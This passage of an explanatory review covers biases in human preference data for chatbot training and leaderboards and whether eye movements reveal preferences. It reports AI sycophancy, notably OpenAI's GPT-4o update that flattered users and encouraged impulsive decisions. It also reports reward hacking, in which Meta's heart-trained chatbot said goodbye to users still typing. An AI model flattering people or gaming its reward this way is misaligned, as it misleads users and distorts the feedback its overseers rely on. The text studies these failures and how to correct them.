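The model estimates c from the votes, so a chatbot's strength score no longer rises just because it writes more. Rankings changed once the operators controlled for length and markdown (the headings, bold type and lists in an answer). According to Arena, which now runs the leaderboard, length mattered more than markdown.

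LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added controls for the number of emojis and how positive the answer sounds, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a rival leaderboard, also adjusts for loading time. These adjustments can't show that style caused the votes. LMArena acknowledges that cheerful answers might also tend to be better, in which case controlling for cheerfulness also removes some real differences in quality from the scores. LMSYS also accepted that style is a legitimate part of what people prefer.

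### Attractive images and the halo effect

Overall ratings of generated images can favour looks over faithfulness to the prompt. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of generated images, overall and on six separate attributes. Overall ratings correlated strongly with aesthetic quality, style, correct anatomy and the absence of visual glitches. They correlated least with whether the image contained the objects the prompt asked for. That may suit someone who wants a poster but not someone who needs a diagram with four labelled parts, and a single overall rating cannot distinguish these two needs.

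Correlations like these could reflect a halo effect, in which a good or bad overall impression influences judgements of separate qualities. An image's beauty might make its anatomy look more convincing. But better image generators probably produce both prettier images and more accurate anatomy, which would create the same correlation without any bias. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change an image's beauty while keeping its anatomy the same.

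Hosking and colleagues came closer to such a test with text. They sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions than answers shown with the right prompt, even though the prompt doesn't affect whether an answer is accurate or consistent with itself. The researchers suspect that raters formed a poor first impression and then expected to find errors. Some raters may instead have read the misplaced answer as a false reply to the question, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

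Asking for separate scores may do little to correct a halo effect, because the same impression would influence each score. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. The paper proposed scoring each quality separately. This significantly improved language models' evaluations, especially of accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' ratings.

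### Confident tone

Checking facts takes effort, and readers have little reason to do it when an answer sounds confident. Hosking and colleagues measured this effect by giving models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked which answers contained factual errors. The researchers checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rate.

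| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | The researchers found one in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more confident, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. (The table leaves out refusals.) The researchers' figures are rough because they checked only about 60 answers for each tone, which gives a margin of error of about ten points either way. They also knew what the experiment was about and could presumably recognise the tone. Still, their lowest error rate is well above any rate the crowdworkers reported.

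Answers that sounded more assertive also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Assertiveness may raise scores, or good answers may come across as more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received similar scores. They call this evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

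Replacing human raters with a language model may replace a bias towards confidence with a bias towards caution. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) analysed a dataset of answers about images rated by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges, such as "likely" and "suggests", as the rejected ones. A developer who mixes human and model labels could therefore reward confidence in one part of the data and caution in another.

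### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues traced it partly to preference labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) summarises their findings: several commercial assistants were sycophantic, and raters in existing human preference data were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views.

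In a later test, Bharadwaj and colleagues found no such preference. They used questions that contained an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques, and rewrote the answers to agree excessively. People chose the rewritten version about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time.

Two features of that test probably made flattery less appealing. The flattery in the rewritten answers was exaggerated, with lines like “You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!”, and the raters were reading praise of someone else's opinion, which a paid annotator has little reason to enjoy. Chatbot users who give a thumbs up or down are judging praise of their own ideas, so sycophancy could be a much bigger problem in user feedback than in annotator labels.

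### Order, earlier tasks and fatigue

The order in which answers appear can also sway a choice, as it did with the identical stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's study. Good measurements of this effect for chatbot answers are hard to find, but developers can easily correct for it by shuffling the answers. Suppose again that A is better by 0.3, and that whichever answer comes first gains 0.5. If the developer puts A first for half the raters, 69% of that half choose it and 45% of the other half do. Overall, A wins 57% of comparisons, almost exactly what it would win without the bias. Shuffling turns an advantage for one answer into noise, but it doesn't remove biases caused by layout or tone, because those stay with the answer wherever it appears.

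Anchoring is the influence of early information on later judgements. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham et al., 2026) gives the example of a doctor who sees asthma on a patient's chart and then discounts signs of heart failure. Similarly, a rater who has just read an outstanding answer might rate the next one too harshly.

Hosking and colleagues found that when people checked answers for specific errors before giving an overall score, their scores tracked those errors more closely than the scores of people who skipped the checklist. The checklist changed which answers people liked without making them much harsher, as the average score for each source of answers moved by no more than 0.13 points on the five-point scale. A developer who wants raters to care about accuracy might want such a checklist, but two datasets collected with different checklists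 would not measure the same thing.

Tired or upset raters might also judge differently. Horter and colleagues cite research showing that people rely more on mental shortcuts when, for example, they are short of time, which suggests that tired raters would judge more by length and tone. Academic studies are poorly suited to detecting this. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, let each person judge at most three pairs per study, while commercial annotators may make such comparisons all day.

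### A chatbot that agreed too much

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

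OpenAI's pre-release tests failed to detect the model's sycophancy for a related reason. The company gave the new model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one using thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the results were good. But if people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a flattering model will do well both in training and in a test based on thumbs. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it. None of the pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

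This account does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without those ratings. It also called its explanation an early assessment.

### Hearts as a reward

Meta ran that kind of comparison with the heart-shaped Love reactions on its chatbot. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which would receive a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts, and gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

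| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing “bye” |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The method raised the rate of hearts by 28%, but the base was so low that this is only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also learned to say goodbye, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation and messages containing “bye” were twice as likely as average to get one. In some conversations, the version with the greatest weight on hearts kept saying goodbye to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

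This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward. The flaw here was a correlation between hearts and goodbyes that had nothing to do with quality. People tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, when goodbyes also occur, and a reward model trained on hearts can't separate this effect of timing from the quality of the response.

Han and colleagues had good reasons to trust hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained to attract hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in the rate at which users left hearts. Users who left more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active in their second week. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, so the researchers recommend using it only alongside separate checks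 on accuracy, helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness scores in the table come from another reward model, trained on annotators' preferences. They show that users and annotators favor different things, but the annotators could be wrong too.

People do not always prefer warmth when comparing answers. *HumT DumT* (2025) found that in PRISM, the dataset of scored conversations that Ghafouri and colleagues checked for inconsistency, preferred answers were about 4% less human-like in tone than rejected ones, except in greetings. Scoring an answer about politics is a different task from leaving a heart after a chat about one's day, so a developer can make a chatbot warmer or cooler by choosing which kind of feedback to use.

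### Giving suspect labels less weight

Horter and colleagues propose correcting for bias during training. Their method adds a number β, called the rationality parameter, to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

If β is high, people nearly always choose the answer with the higher score. If β is 0, they choose at random and their labels carry no information. Developers normally use one value for every label. Horter and colleagues instead have a language model estimate D, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced a particular choice, and set

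β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply β falls. For example, with θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a label with a 90% chance of bias gets a β of 0.02, and a label with a 10% chance gets 0.98.

Suppose three raters are swayed by a bias, one isn't, and the reward model starts with equal scores for both answers. Each label changes the difference between the scores in proportion to its β. The three biased labels together contribute about 0.05 in favour of the worse answer, and the good label contributes 0.98 in favour of the better one, so training favours the better answer. Lowering β equally for all four labels would not help, because the three biased labels would still outweigh the good one.

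The researchers tested this on questions designed to trigger well-known reasoning errors, such as the Linda problem. People who read a description of a politically active woman tend to judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. For each question, the researchers paired the correct answer with the tempting wrong one and created labels in which the wrong answer won three times out of four.

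With a fixed β, the trained model answered about 1.7% of the questions in the larger dataset correctly. Labels that were wrong 75% of the time produced a model that was wrong about 98% of the time, because training pushes a model towards whichever answer scores higher, even if the margin is small. With the variable β, the model was correct 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training. When half the labels were wrong, the model was correct 82.7% of the time with the variable β and 47.9% with the fixed one. A separate test of truthfulness showed no significant change.

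These effects are large, but none of the biased labels came from human raters. The researchers also relied on questions with known answers to choose k and θ, and on 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the detector where it tended to point the wrong way. Success depended heavily on the detector's accuracy. The share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the detector identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by one point at most for the four where it was little better than chance.

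This raises a doubt about using the method against flattery or hedging. Every question in the experiment had a correct answer, so the detector could in principle work out which choice was mistaken, but preferring a warm reply to a blunt one is not a logical error. Language model judges also appear to be more susceptible to flattery than people are, and a detector that shares a bias with some raters might mark down those who resisted it. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they want risks paternalism. They defend doing so only where long-running psychological research shows that people choose less rationally.

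### An audit for the raters' state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that a rater's condition could bias ratings, because annotators under prolonged stress might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If a fraction f of labels come from raters in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the average probability across all labels rises by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, a comforting answer's win rate would rise from 50% to 53%.

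In the Bradley–Terry model, a three-point shift adds about 0.12 to the gap between the two scores. Training then multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. The values of f and δ are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Shared working conditions would also make the problem harder to detect. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The shift is no larger, but the developer's estimate of people's preferences is much less precise than it would be with 1,000 independent raters. Checking whether raters agree with each other would not help, because people under the same strain may well agree.

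The paper proposes an audit and reports no data. An auditor would give a chatbot 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and borderline safety cases, and collect at least five answers to each. Software would then measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how much validation it offers before suggesting help. The paper's hypothesis is that these features will be strong on the distressing prompts and close to normal on the neutral ones. If the chatbot is simply friendly, they should rise about equally across all four kinds of prompt.

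A chatbot could show the predicted pattern because its developer wanted it to comfort people in distress, so the audit cannot establish that stressed raters were the cause. The planned pilot study would reveal even less about human raters, because it would compare three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model trained with many preference labels from GPT-4o. The evidence that annotation work is distressing comes mainly from content moderation, where people review violent and abusive material, rather than from work comparing chatbot answers.

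A direct test would need records of who labelled each item, when, and how many hours of which material they had already reviewed. AI companies and their contractors hold those records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suggest controlled experiments in which people rate answers under neutral or stressful conditions. These would need ethical review because they could retraumatise participants.

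## How are eye movements related to preference?

People tend to look longer at things they like, and psychologists have long used looking times to study the preferences of infants, who can't give ratings. Eye tracking might therefore avoid the biases of explicit ratings, but liking isn't the only possible reason for looking longer. People may also come to like something because they have looked at it, or look at it because they have already decided to choose it. Gaze would predict choices in all three cases, but it could give a developer information about the preference beyond the choice itself only if liking caused the looking.

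### The gaze cascade

In *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*, Shimojo, Simion and colleagues (2003) showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. For each instant before people pressed a key to answer, the researchers calculated how often they were looking at the face they went on to choose. This was about 50% early on, then climbed over roughly the last second, reaching 83% for pairs that were about equally attractive. The researchers called this climb the gaze cascade.

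The researchers explained the climb in gaze as a feedback loop in which people look more at what they like, looking makes them like it more, and the stronger liking draws their eyes back until they are ready to decide. The climb was smaller when one face was clearly more attractive, which they took as a sign that gaze contributes most when people have little other basis for choosing. It was also smaller when people had to pick the rounder face or the less attractive one. Only five people took part in each version of the experiment.

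To test whether looking could create a preference, the researchers then controlled where people looked. Two faces that a person had rated about equally appeared in turn on opposite sides of the screen, one for 900 milliseconds and the other for 300. The person followed them with their eyes. People chose the face they had seen for longer 59.0% of the time after six rounds and 59.2% after twelve. Two rounds had no detectable effect (51.2%).

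Seeing a face for longer was apparently not enough to make people prefer it. When both faces appeared in the centre of the screen, so that nobody had to move their eyes, people chose the longer-shown face 45.8% of the time. When people stared at the centre while the faces alternated at the sides, they chose it 49.8% of the time. Looking longer at a face also made little difference to whether people judged it rounder (51.8%). The researchers concluded that moving the eyes towards something contributes to liking it, although each of these control groups had only ten people.

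### Liking or choosing?

Other researchers have since found the cascade in tasks where the feedback loop does not predict it. When Mackenzie Glaholt and Eyal Reingold asked people to pick the most unusual of several photographs, people's gaze moved towards the chosen photograph much as it did when they picked a favourite. *Gaze Bias in Preference Judgments by Younger and Older Adults* lists six papers that found similar patterns in preference and non-preference decisions. *The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias* reports that people look more at the item they select even when the task is to pick one they do not want, and concludes that the bias is a general feature of visual decisions.

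In an experiment about liking, people usually choose what they like, but not necessarily in a shop. *The Tell-Tale Look* (Gunia and Murnighan, 2015) gives the example of a car buyer who looks at a Ferrari because it is attractive and at a Honda because they may buy it. In its four experiments, how long people looked at an item predicted their preferences well when prices were absent or moderate, but less reliably when prices were extreme.

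Eye movements in the last second before a choice are easier to interpret when the pictures are removed before people answer. In *The effect of gaze-contingent stimulus elimination on preference judgments*, Morii and Sakagami (2015) showed eight people pairs of abstract shapes, with one shape in each pair picked in advance as the target. Once a person had looked at both shapes, both disappeared the next time the person looked at the target. People chose the target 49.1% of the time, so looking at it last did not make them more likely to choose it. Yet about half a second before they pressed a key, their eyes drifted towards the side of the empty screen where their chosen shape had been. They could not have been gathering information there, and Morii and Sakagami suggest that they may have been preparing their response.

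Eight other people took part in a version with no target, in which both shapes vanished as soon as the person looked back at either one. They chose the shape they were looking at 57.5% of the time. Gaze could therefore predict choices to some extent even though a very similar procedure had failed to control them. (The shapes may have been a poor test of control, because people repeated the same choice on about 80% of pairs and so probably had fairly firm preferences.)

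### The attentional drift-diffusion model

*Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* (Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, 2010) turns the idea that looking affects choosing into a mathematical model. It extends the drift-diffusion model, in which the brain adds up noisy evidence for two options until the total reaches the threshold for a choice. In the attentional version, evidence for an option counts for less while the person is looking at the other one.

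The total starts at zero. Positive values favour the left option and negative values favour the right. If r_left and r_right are the values of the options to the person, the average direction in which the evidence moves, called the drift, is

r_left − θ × r_right while the eyes are on the left

θ × r_left − r_right while the eyes are on the right

Each millisecond, a constant converts the drift into a small step, and the model adds random noise. The person looks back and forth between the options until the steps add up to +1, when they choose the left option, or −1, when they choose the right. The parameter θ (theta), which ranges from 0 to 1, sets the weight of the option they aren't looking at. At θ = 1 gaze makes no difference, and at θ = 0 only the option they are looking at affects the drift.

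Suppose the left snack is worth 3, the right one is worth 4, and θ is 0.3. While the person looks left, the drift is 3 − 0.3 × 4 = +1.8. While they look right, it is 0.3 × 3 − 4 = −3.1. If they divide their time equally, the average drift is −0.65, towards the right snack, which they prefer. If they spend 70% of the time looking left, the average drift is 0.7 × 1.8 − 0.3 × 3.1 = +0.33, towards the snack they like less.

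Because of the noise, neither result is certain. If we treat the average drift as constant and use the step size and noise that Krajbich and colleagues estimated, the chance of choosing left is 1 / (1 + exp(−drift)).

| Looking time on the left snack | Average drift | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.65 | 34% |
| 63% | about 0 | 50% |
| 70% | +0.33 | 58% |

This formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, except that the gap between the two options depends on where the person looked. If the formula is right, gaze partly causes the choice that it is supposed to reveal. Something irrelevant that drew annotators' eyes to the left answer would also bias their labels toward it. A developer who compared the gaze data with the labels would find that they agreed, and might wrongly take this as confirmation.

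When both options are unpleasant, the rule predicts a bias against the one being looked at. If both snacks are worth −3, looking left produces a drift of −3 + 0.9 = −2.1, which is towards the right. An annotator comparing two bad answers might therefore reject the one they looked at longer. Krajbich and colleagues didn't test this, because they left out foods that the person had rated below zero.

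In their experiment, 39 students who had not eaten for three hours rated 70 snacks, made 100 choices between pairs of them, and then ate the snack from one of their choices. A θ of 0.3 fitted the pooled data best, meaning that a snack's value counted 70% less while the student was looking at the other snack. When the researchers fitted each student separately, the average θ was 0.52, but it varied widely between students.

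The students were no more likely to look first at the snack they preferred, and the length of their later looks barely depended on how much they liked the snack they were looking at. But they were more likely to choose a snack they had looked at for longer. This suggests that looking influenced the choice, though Krajbich and colleagues cautioned that their data alone could not establish this.

### Does the decision come first?

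Krajbich later helped to test the model against data from six studies of food choice. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026) tested two predictions that follow from the model multiplying value by attention.

Moving the eyes from the right snack to the left one changes the drift by (1 − θ) × (r_left + r_right), which is 4.9 for snacks worth 3 and 4 but 11.9 for snacks worth 8 and 9. People should therefore be more inclined to choose whatever they looked at last when both options are very attractive. In the four datasets that allowed a test of this prediction, the link between the last look and the choice either did not change reliably or became weaker as the options became more attractive.

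The model's other prediction is that people who choose the snack they had rated lower probably looked at it for an unusually long time, since the extra looking had to make up for the lower rating. But the chosen snack's lead in looking time was about the same whether or not the choice matched the ratings.

Zylberberg and colleagues propose that much of the link between gaze and choice arises after the decision. In their account, a person silently settles on a snack, looks at it, and presses the key a little later. The eyes jump abruptly on each trial, but the jump might come 600 milliseconds before the key press on one trial and 200 on another, so the average over many trials shows a gradual rise in gaze towards the chosen snack, known as the gaze cascade. The researchers fitted this model using only choices and response times, and it still reproduced the cascade. Gaze also kept shifting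 towards the chosen snack after the key press, when it could no longer affect the choice.

This explanation is incomplete. When people looked at the snacks only two or three times in total, a longer first look made them more likely to choose the snack they had seen first, which a decision made later in the trial can't explain. Brain imaging also suggests that gaze has some influence during the decision. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* reports that gaze amplified signals of accumulated value in a region involved in planning movements. Zylberberg and colleagues combined the two models, but the combined model still wrongly predicted a larger gaze bias when people chose the snack they had rated lower.

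### How much can looking change a choice?

The best estimates of how gaze affects choice come from experiments that manipulate gaze. *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (Bhatnagar and Orquin, 2022) combined such experiments. Giving people more time to look at one of two options led them to choose it 54.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Controlling which option people looked at last had a slightly smaller effect (53.2%), and controlling which they looked at first had no clear effect (50.7%). Correcting for a small degree of publication bias reduced the estimates slightly.

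These effects are much smaller than the attentional drift-diffusion model suggests. For two snacks both worth 4, the formula above predicts that giving one of them 60% of the looking time raises its chance of being chosen to 64%. Zylberberg and colleagues think that the original model overestimated how much looking matters because it treated gaze after the decision as an influence on it.

A shift from 50% to 54.1% is an advantage of about 0.16 on the Bradley–Terry scale, a quarter of the advantage of list-style formatting in the data Bharadwaj and colleagues examined. The causal effect of gaze is therefore probably a modest source of bias in labels, but it would not average out if the same option attracted most annotators' gaze.

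In many of the recent experiments, researchers wait until a person looks at a target and then ask them to choose. In 2015, Philip Pärnamets and colleagues reported that they could sway moral judgements this way. Ben Newell and Mike Le Pelley later argued that the design itself might have produced the result. A known problem is that researchers sometimes discard trials on which the person never looked at the target long enough to trigger the question. The person presumably often preferred the other option on those trials, so discarding them makes the target look more popular. *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements* (Falandays and Spivey, 2020) replicated the original experiments with adjusted materials and offered a drift-diffusion model to explain how the timing could bias the judgement.

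Le Pelley and Newell (2026), in *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, kept every such trial in their own experiments. They had 217 students choose between a guaranteed number of points and a 50% chance of a larger number. On the important trials, the options vanished once the student had looked at one option, the target, for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other for at least 250. The computer adjusted the amounts from trial to trial to find where each student was indifferent between the two options. Students treated 100 guaranteed points as equal to a 50% chance of 283 points when the safe option was the target, and to a 50% chance of 266 when the risky option was.

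The students had usually looked at the target last, but not for longer overall. Le Pelley and Newell therefore argue that neither longer exposure nor the feedback loop of the gaze cascade can explain the shift. The students also made easy choices, in which one option was far better, and they picked that option more than 95% of the time.

Asking people to choose at a moment that depends on their gaze still has a weakness. If someone wavers between the options and looks at whichever they currently favour, the computer will tend to ask for a choice when they favour the target. They would then choose the target more often even if looking at it had no effect. Controlling how long each option is visible avoids this problem. Pleskac, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option's Value*, controlled people's viewing and found that it affected preferences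 more than comparable perceptual judgements, which suggests that attention adds to an option's value.

### Choosing between AI-generated images

In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) studied a task much closer to an annotator's work than judging snacks or faces. They recorded the gaze of 30 people comparing AI-generated images. Each person made 60 comparisons, for 1,800 in all. For each comparison, the screen showed a text prompt and two realistic images. Participants pressed an arrow key to choose the image they preferred, then rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They had no time limit and no instructions on what makes an image good. The average comparison took 11 seconds.

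The gaze cascade appeared again. People looked about equally at the images until roughly a second before the key press, when their gaze began to shift toward the one they chose. By the key press, they were looking at it about 80% of the time. The shift was about the same for confident and unconfident choices.

The researchers then trained simple statistical models to predict people's answers from 23 measures of gaze, and tested the models on people who were not in the training data.

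| Predicting | From | Accuracy | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which image the person chose | Last fixation only | 76% | 50% |
| | All gaze measures | 75.1% | 50% |
| | All except the last fixation | 67.6% | 50% |
| Whether the person was confident | Number of switches between images | 66.1% | 55% |
| | All gaze measures | 62.4% | 55% |
| | Response time | 58.1% | 55% |

Adding the other 22 measures to the last fixation did not improve predictions of the choice. The first fixation alone did not predict the choice, so people did not tend to look first at the image they would prefer.

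Papadopoulos and colleagues interpret the 67.6% as evidence that gaze favours the chosen image throughout the comparison, not just at the end. Over the whole comparison, people looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds and the other for 2.13, and returned to the chosen image slightly more often (3.3 times against 2.9). The difference in looking time was very consistent across people, but only 0.17 seconds.

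The last second could account for the whole difference in viewing time. If the share of gaze on the chosen image rises from 50% to 80% during that second, it averages about 65%. The chosen image would then gain 0.2 to 0.3 seconds over the other, provided people spent most of the second looking at the images. Leaving out the location of the last fixation does not remove this time, because it still counts towards each image's total. To show that gaze reveals a preference earlier, the researchers would have to calculate all the measures without the last second or two.

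#### Why the last look may add nothing

If people look at the chosen image because they have already chosen it, their last look reflects the same choice as the key press, but less accurately. A developer who already has the key press would then learn nothing more about the person's taste from the last look. A developer who used the last look instead would get the wrong answer in 24% of comparisons. In Wu's experiments with deliberately reversed labels, a lower error rate was enough to halve the gap between a small reward model's scores for good and bad answers.

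A gaze signal that copies the label would also repeat any bias in the label. An annotator who picks a pretty image without noticing that it ignores the prompt will probably look at that image last, so agreement between gaze and label is not evidence that the label is right.

Gaze would be more useful as a substitute for ratings where there are none, as with the many chatbot users who never rate an answer. But the late shift in gaze seems to depend on the person having to choose between options and press a key, so it may not occur when someone is just reading one answer. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider it premature to train reward models on gaze without labels, because accuracy is modest and the shift comes only a second before a choice that the developer could record directly.

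### Switching as a sign of doubt

Looking back and forth between two images may indicate how difficult a person found the choice, though not which image they prefer. A preference label doesn't record this difficulty, so two annotators can give the same label even when one was certain and the other was nearly guessing.

Papadopoulos and colleagues grouped low and medium confidence together as "uncertain" and left out one person who had reported high confidence in 59 of 60 choices. Predicting uncertainty from the number of times people switched between images was right 66.1% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "uncertain". People made more switches when they were uncertain partly because those choices took longer, but they also switched at a faster rate. They switched 0.38 times a second when they had low confidence and 0.31 when they had high confidence, which is less than one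 extra switch over 11 seconds.

*Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* (Sepulveda and colleagues, 2020) found that more frequent gaze switching was associated with lower reported confidence in food choices, even after accounting for response time and the difference in value between the options. This was true whether people were asked to choose the food they liked or the one they disliked, so switching seems to track doubt regardless of the question.

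It is less clear whether this justifies an eye tracker, since any annotation tool can record response time for free. The gap in accuracy between switches and response time was eight percentage points, but it looks smaller on another measure in the same paper. Given one confident and one uncertain choice at random, the number of switches would rank them correctly 70% of the time and response time 66%. But counting switches requires only knowing which image someone is looking at, so an ordinary webcam might be good enough.

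Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that developers could give confident labels more weight in training, remove uncertain ones, or send uncertain ones to another annotator. Removing uncertain labels could discard useful information, however. Hesitation is the correct response when two images are nearly equal, and a hesitant choice may still favour the better image slightly more often than not. Giving these labels less weight would keep some of that information.

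All these uses assume that confidence is a good guide to a label's reliability. In the small study where people judged the same chatbot answers twice, they repeated stronger preferences more often than slight ones. But in *Sources of confidence in value-based choice*, Brus, Aebersold and colleagues (2021) found that people chose less consistently when they had a less precise sense of what the options were worth, and that this imprecision did not affect how confident they said they were. Some unreliable labels may therefore come from people who feel sure.

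Reported confidence is also an explicit rating with its own biases, and people in the image study used the top of the scale far more than the bottom. A better test would be to have people judge the same images again a few days later and check whether the choices they reverse are the ones with more gaze switching.

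## How well do gaze and mouse movements predict preferences between texts?

People read text word by word and may slow down, go back or give up, so comparing two chatbot answers produces a longer and more varied record of eye movements than comparing two images. The record is also harder to interpret, because someone may linger on an answer that interests them or on one they can't follow.

### Slower reading of rejected answers

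Lopez-Cardona and colleagues built OASST-ETC from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations in which volunteers had ranked the answers to each prompt. They selected 360 prompts and the two answers to each that were furthest apart in the ranking. Their 24 readers, who all had at least a master's degree, read one answer at a time in a laboratory, rated each, and then chose between the two. Each person judged 30 prompts from a set of 45 and could skip those they felt unqualified for. At most three people read any pair of answers.

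Readers spent slightly longer on each word of the rejected answers. The effect size (Cohen's d) was −0.20, meaning the average difference was a fifth of the standard deviation of the differences. Readers also made slightly more fixations per word on rejected answers (−0.17), and their first fixations lasted slightly longer (−0.18). If the differences follow a bell curve, guessing that a reader rejected the answer they read more slowly would be right about 58% of the time.

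Word length can't explain this result, because the chosen answers had longer words, which take longer to read. But the chosen answers also had more words, and people may skim a long answer whatever they think of it, which would lower their time per word. The analysis does not adjust for answer length.

A more serious problem is that the labels "chosen" and "rejected" come from the OpenAssistant volunteers, not the 24 readers. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues kept these labels partly so that other researchers could reproduce the analysis. The readers' own choices matched the volunteers' labels in only 58% of trials, even though the team had deliberately picked contrasting answers.

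If reading time depended only on the reader's own preference, the label would be the opposite of that preference in 42% of trials, which would cancel all but 16% of the effect (58% minus 42%). A measured d of 0.20 would then require a true d of about 1.25, and reading time alone would predict a reader's choice roughly nine times in ten. No study has found accuracy close to that. More likely, some answers took everyone longer to read, and the volunteers had tended to rank those answers lower.

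The paper's synthetic gaze supports this explanation. It was predicted from the text alone, so no reader's opinion could have influenced it, yet it also had longer times per word (d = −0.12) and longer first fixations (d = −0.22) on rejected answers. In the 107 pairs that three people had read, however, only the real recordings still showed clear differences. Slow reading may be a sign of awkward writing, but it is weak evidence of what a particular reader likes.

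The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and is a common sign of mental arousal. It averaged 3.06 microsiemens for chosen answers and 3.05 for rejected ones.

### Predicting other people's verdicts

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, recorded the eye movements of 38 students for a dataset called GREAT. The students, who were not native English speakers, each read 15 pairs of texts drawn from a pool of 39. The texts averaged 65 words and fitted on one screen. Students read the two texts in each pair one after the other, then marked their preference on a five-point scale.

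The paper's main analysis predicts each text's result in MT-Bench, an existing collection of human comparisons between chatbot answers, rather than the students' own preferences. A text scores 2 for a win, 1.5 for a tie and 1 for a loss. The difference matters less here than in OASST-ETC because the students agreed with the MT-Bench verdicts 80% of the time.

He and colleagues tested each gaze measure in a separate statistical model. The last column below converts the coefficients into chances of winning, starting from 50%. This assumes the coefficients are changes in log-odds, which fits the paper's plotted curves.

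| Gaze measure | Coefficient | Effect on a text's chance of having won |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell time per pixel (logarithm) | +0.885 | Doubling it raises the chance to 65% |
| Number of backward eye movements | +0.015 | Ten more raise it to 54% |
| Total fixation time (logarithm) | −0.519 | Doubling it lowers the chance to 41% |

The directions of these effects are puzzling, since winning texts had more dwell time per pixel but less total fixation time. The paper predicted that better texts would have lower dwell time per pixel, which it took as a sign of fluent reading. It found the opposite but still describes the result as support for the hypothesis, reinterpreting long dwell time as engagement.

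Text length may explain some of these results. The backward eye movements are a raw count, so longer texts will usually have more of them. The paper's main text-based measure also usually rises with length, because it adds up how improbable each word is according to a language model. Texts with a higher total did better, perhaps because they contained surprising ideas, as the paper suggests, or because they were longer.

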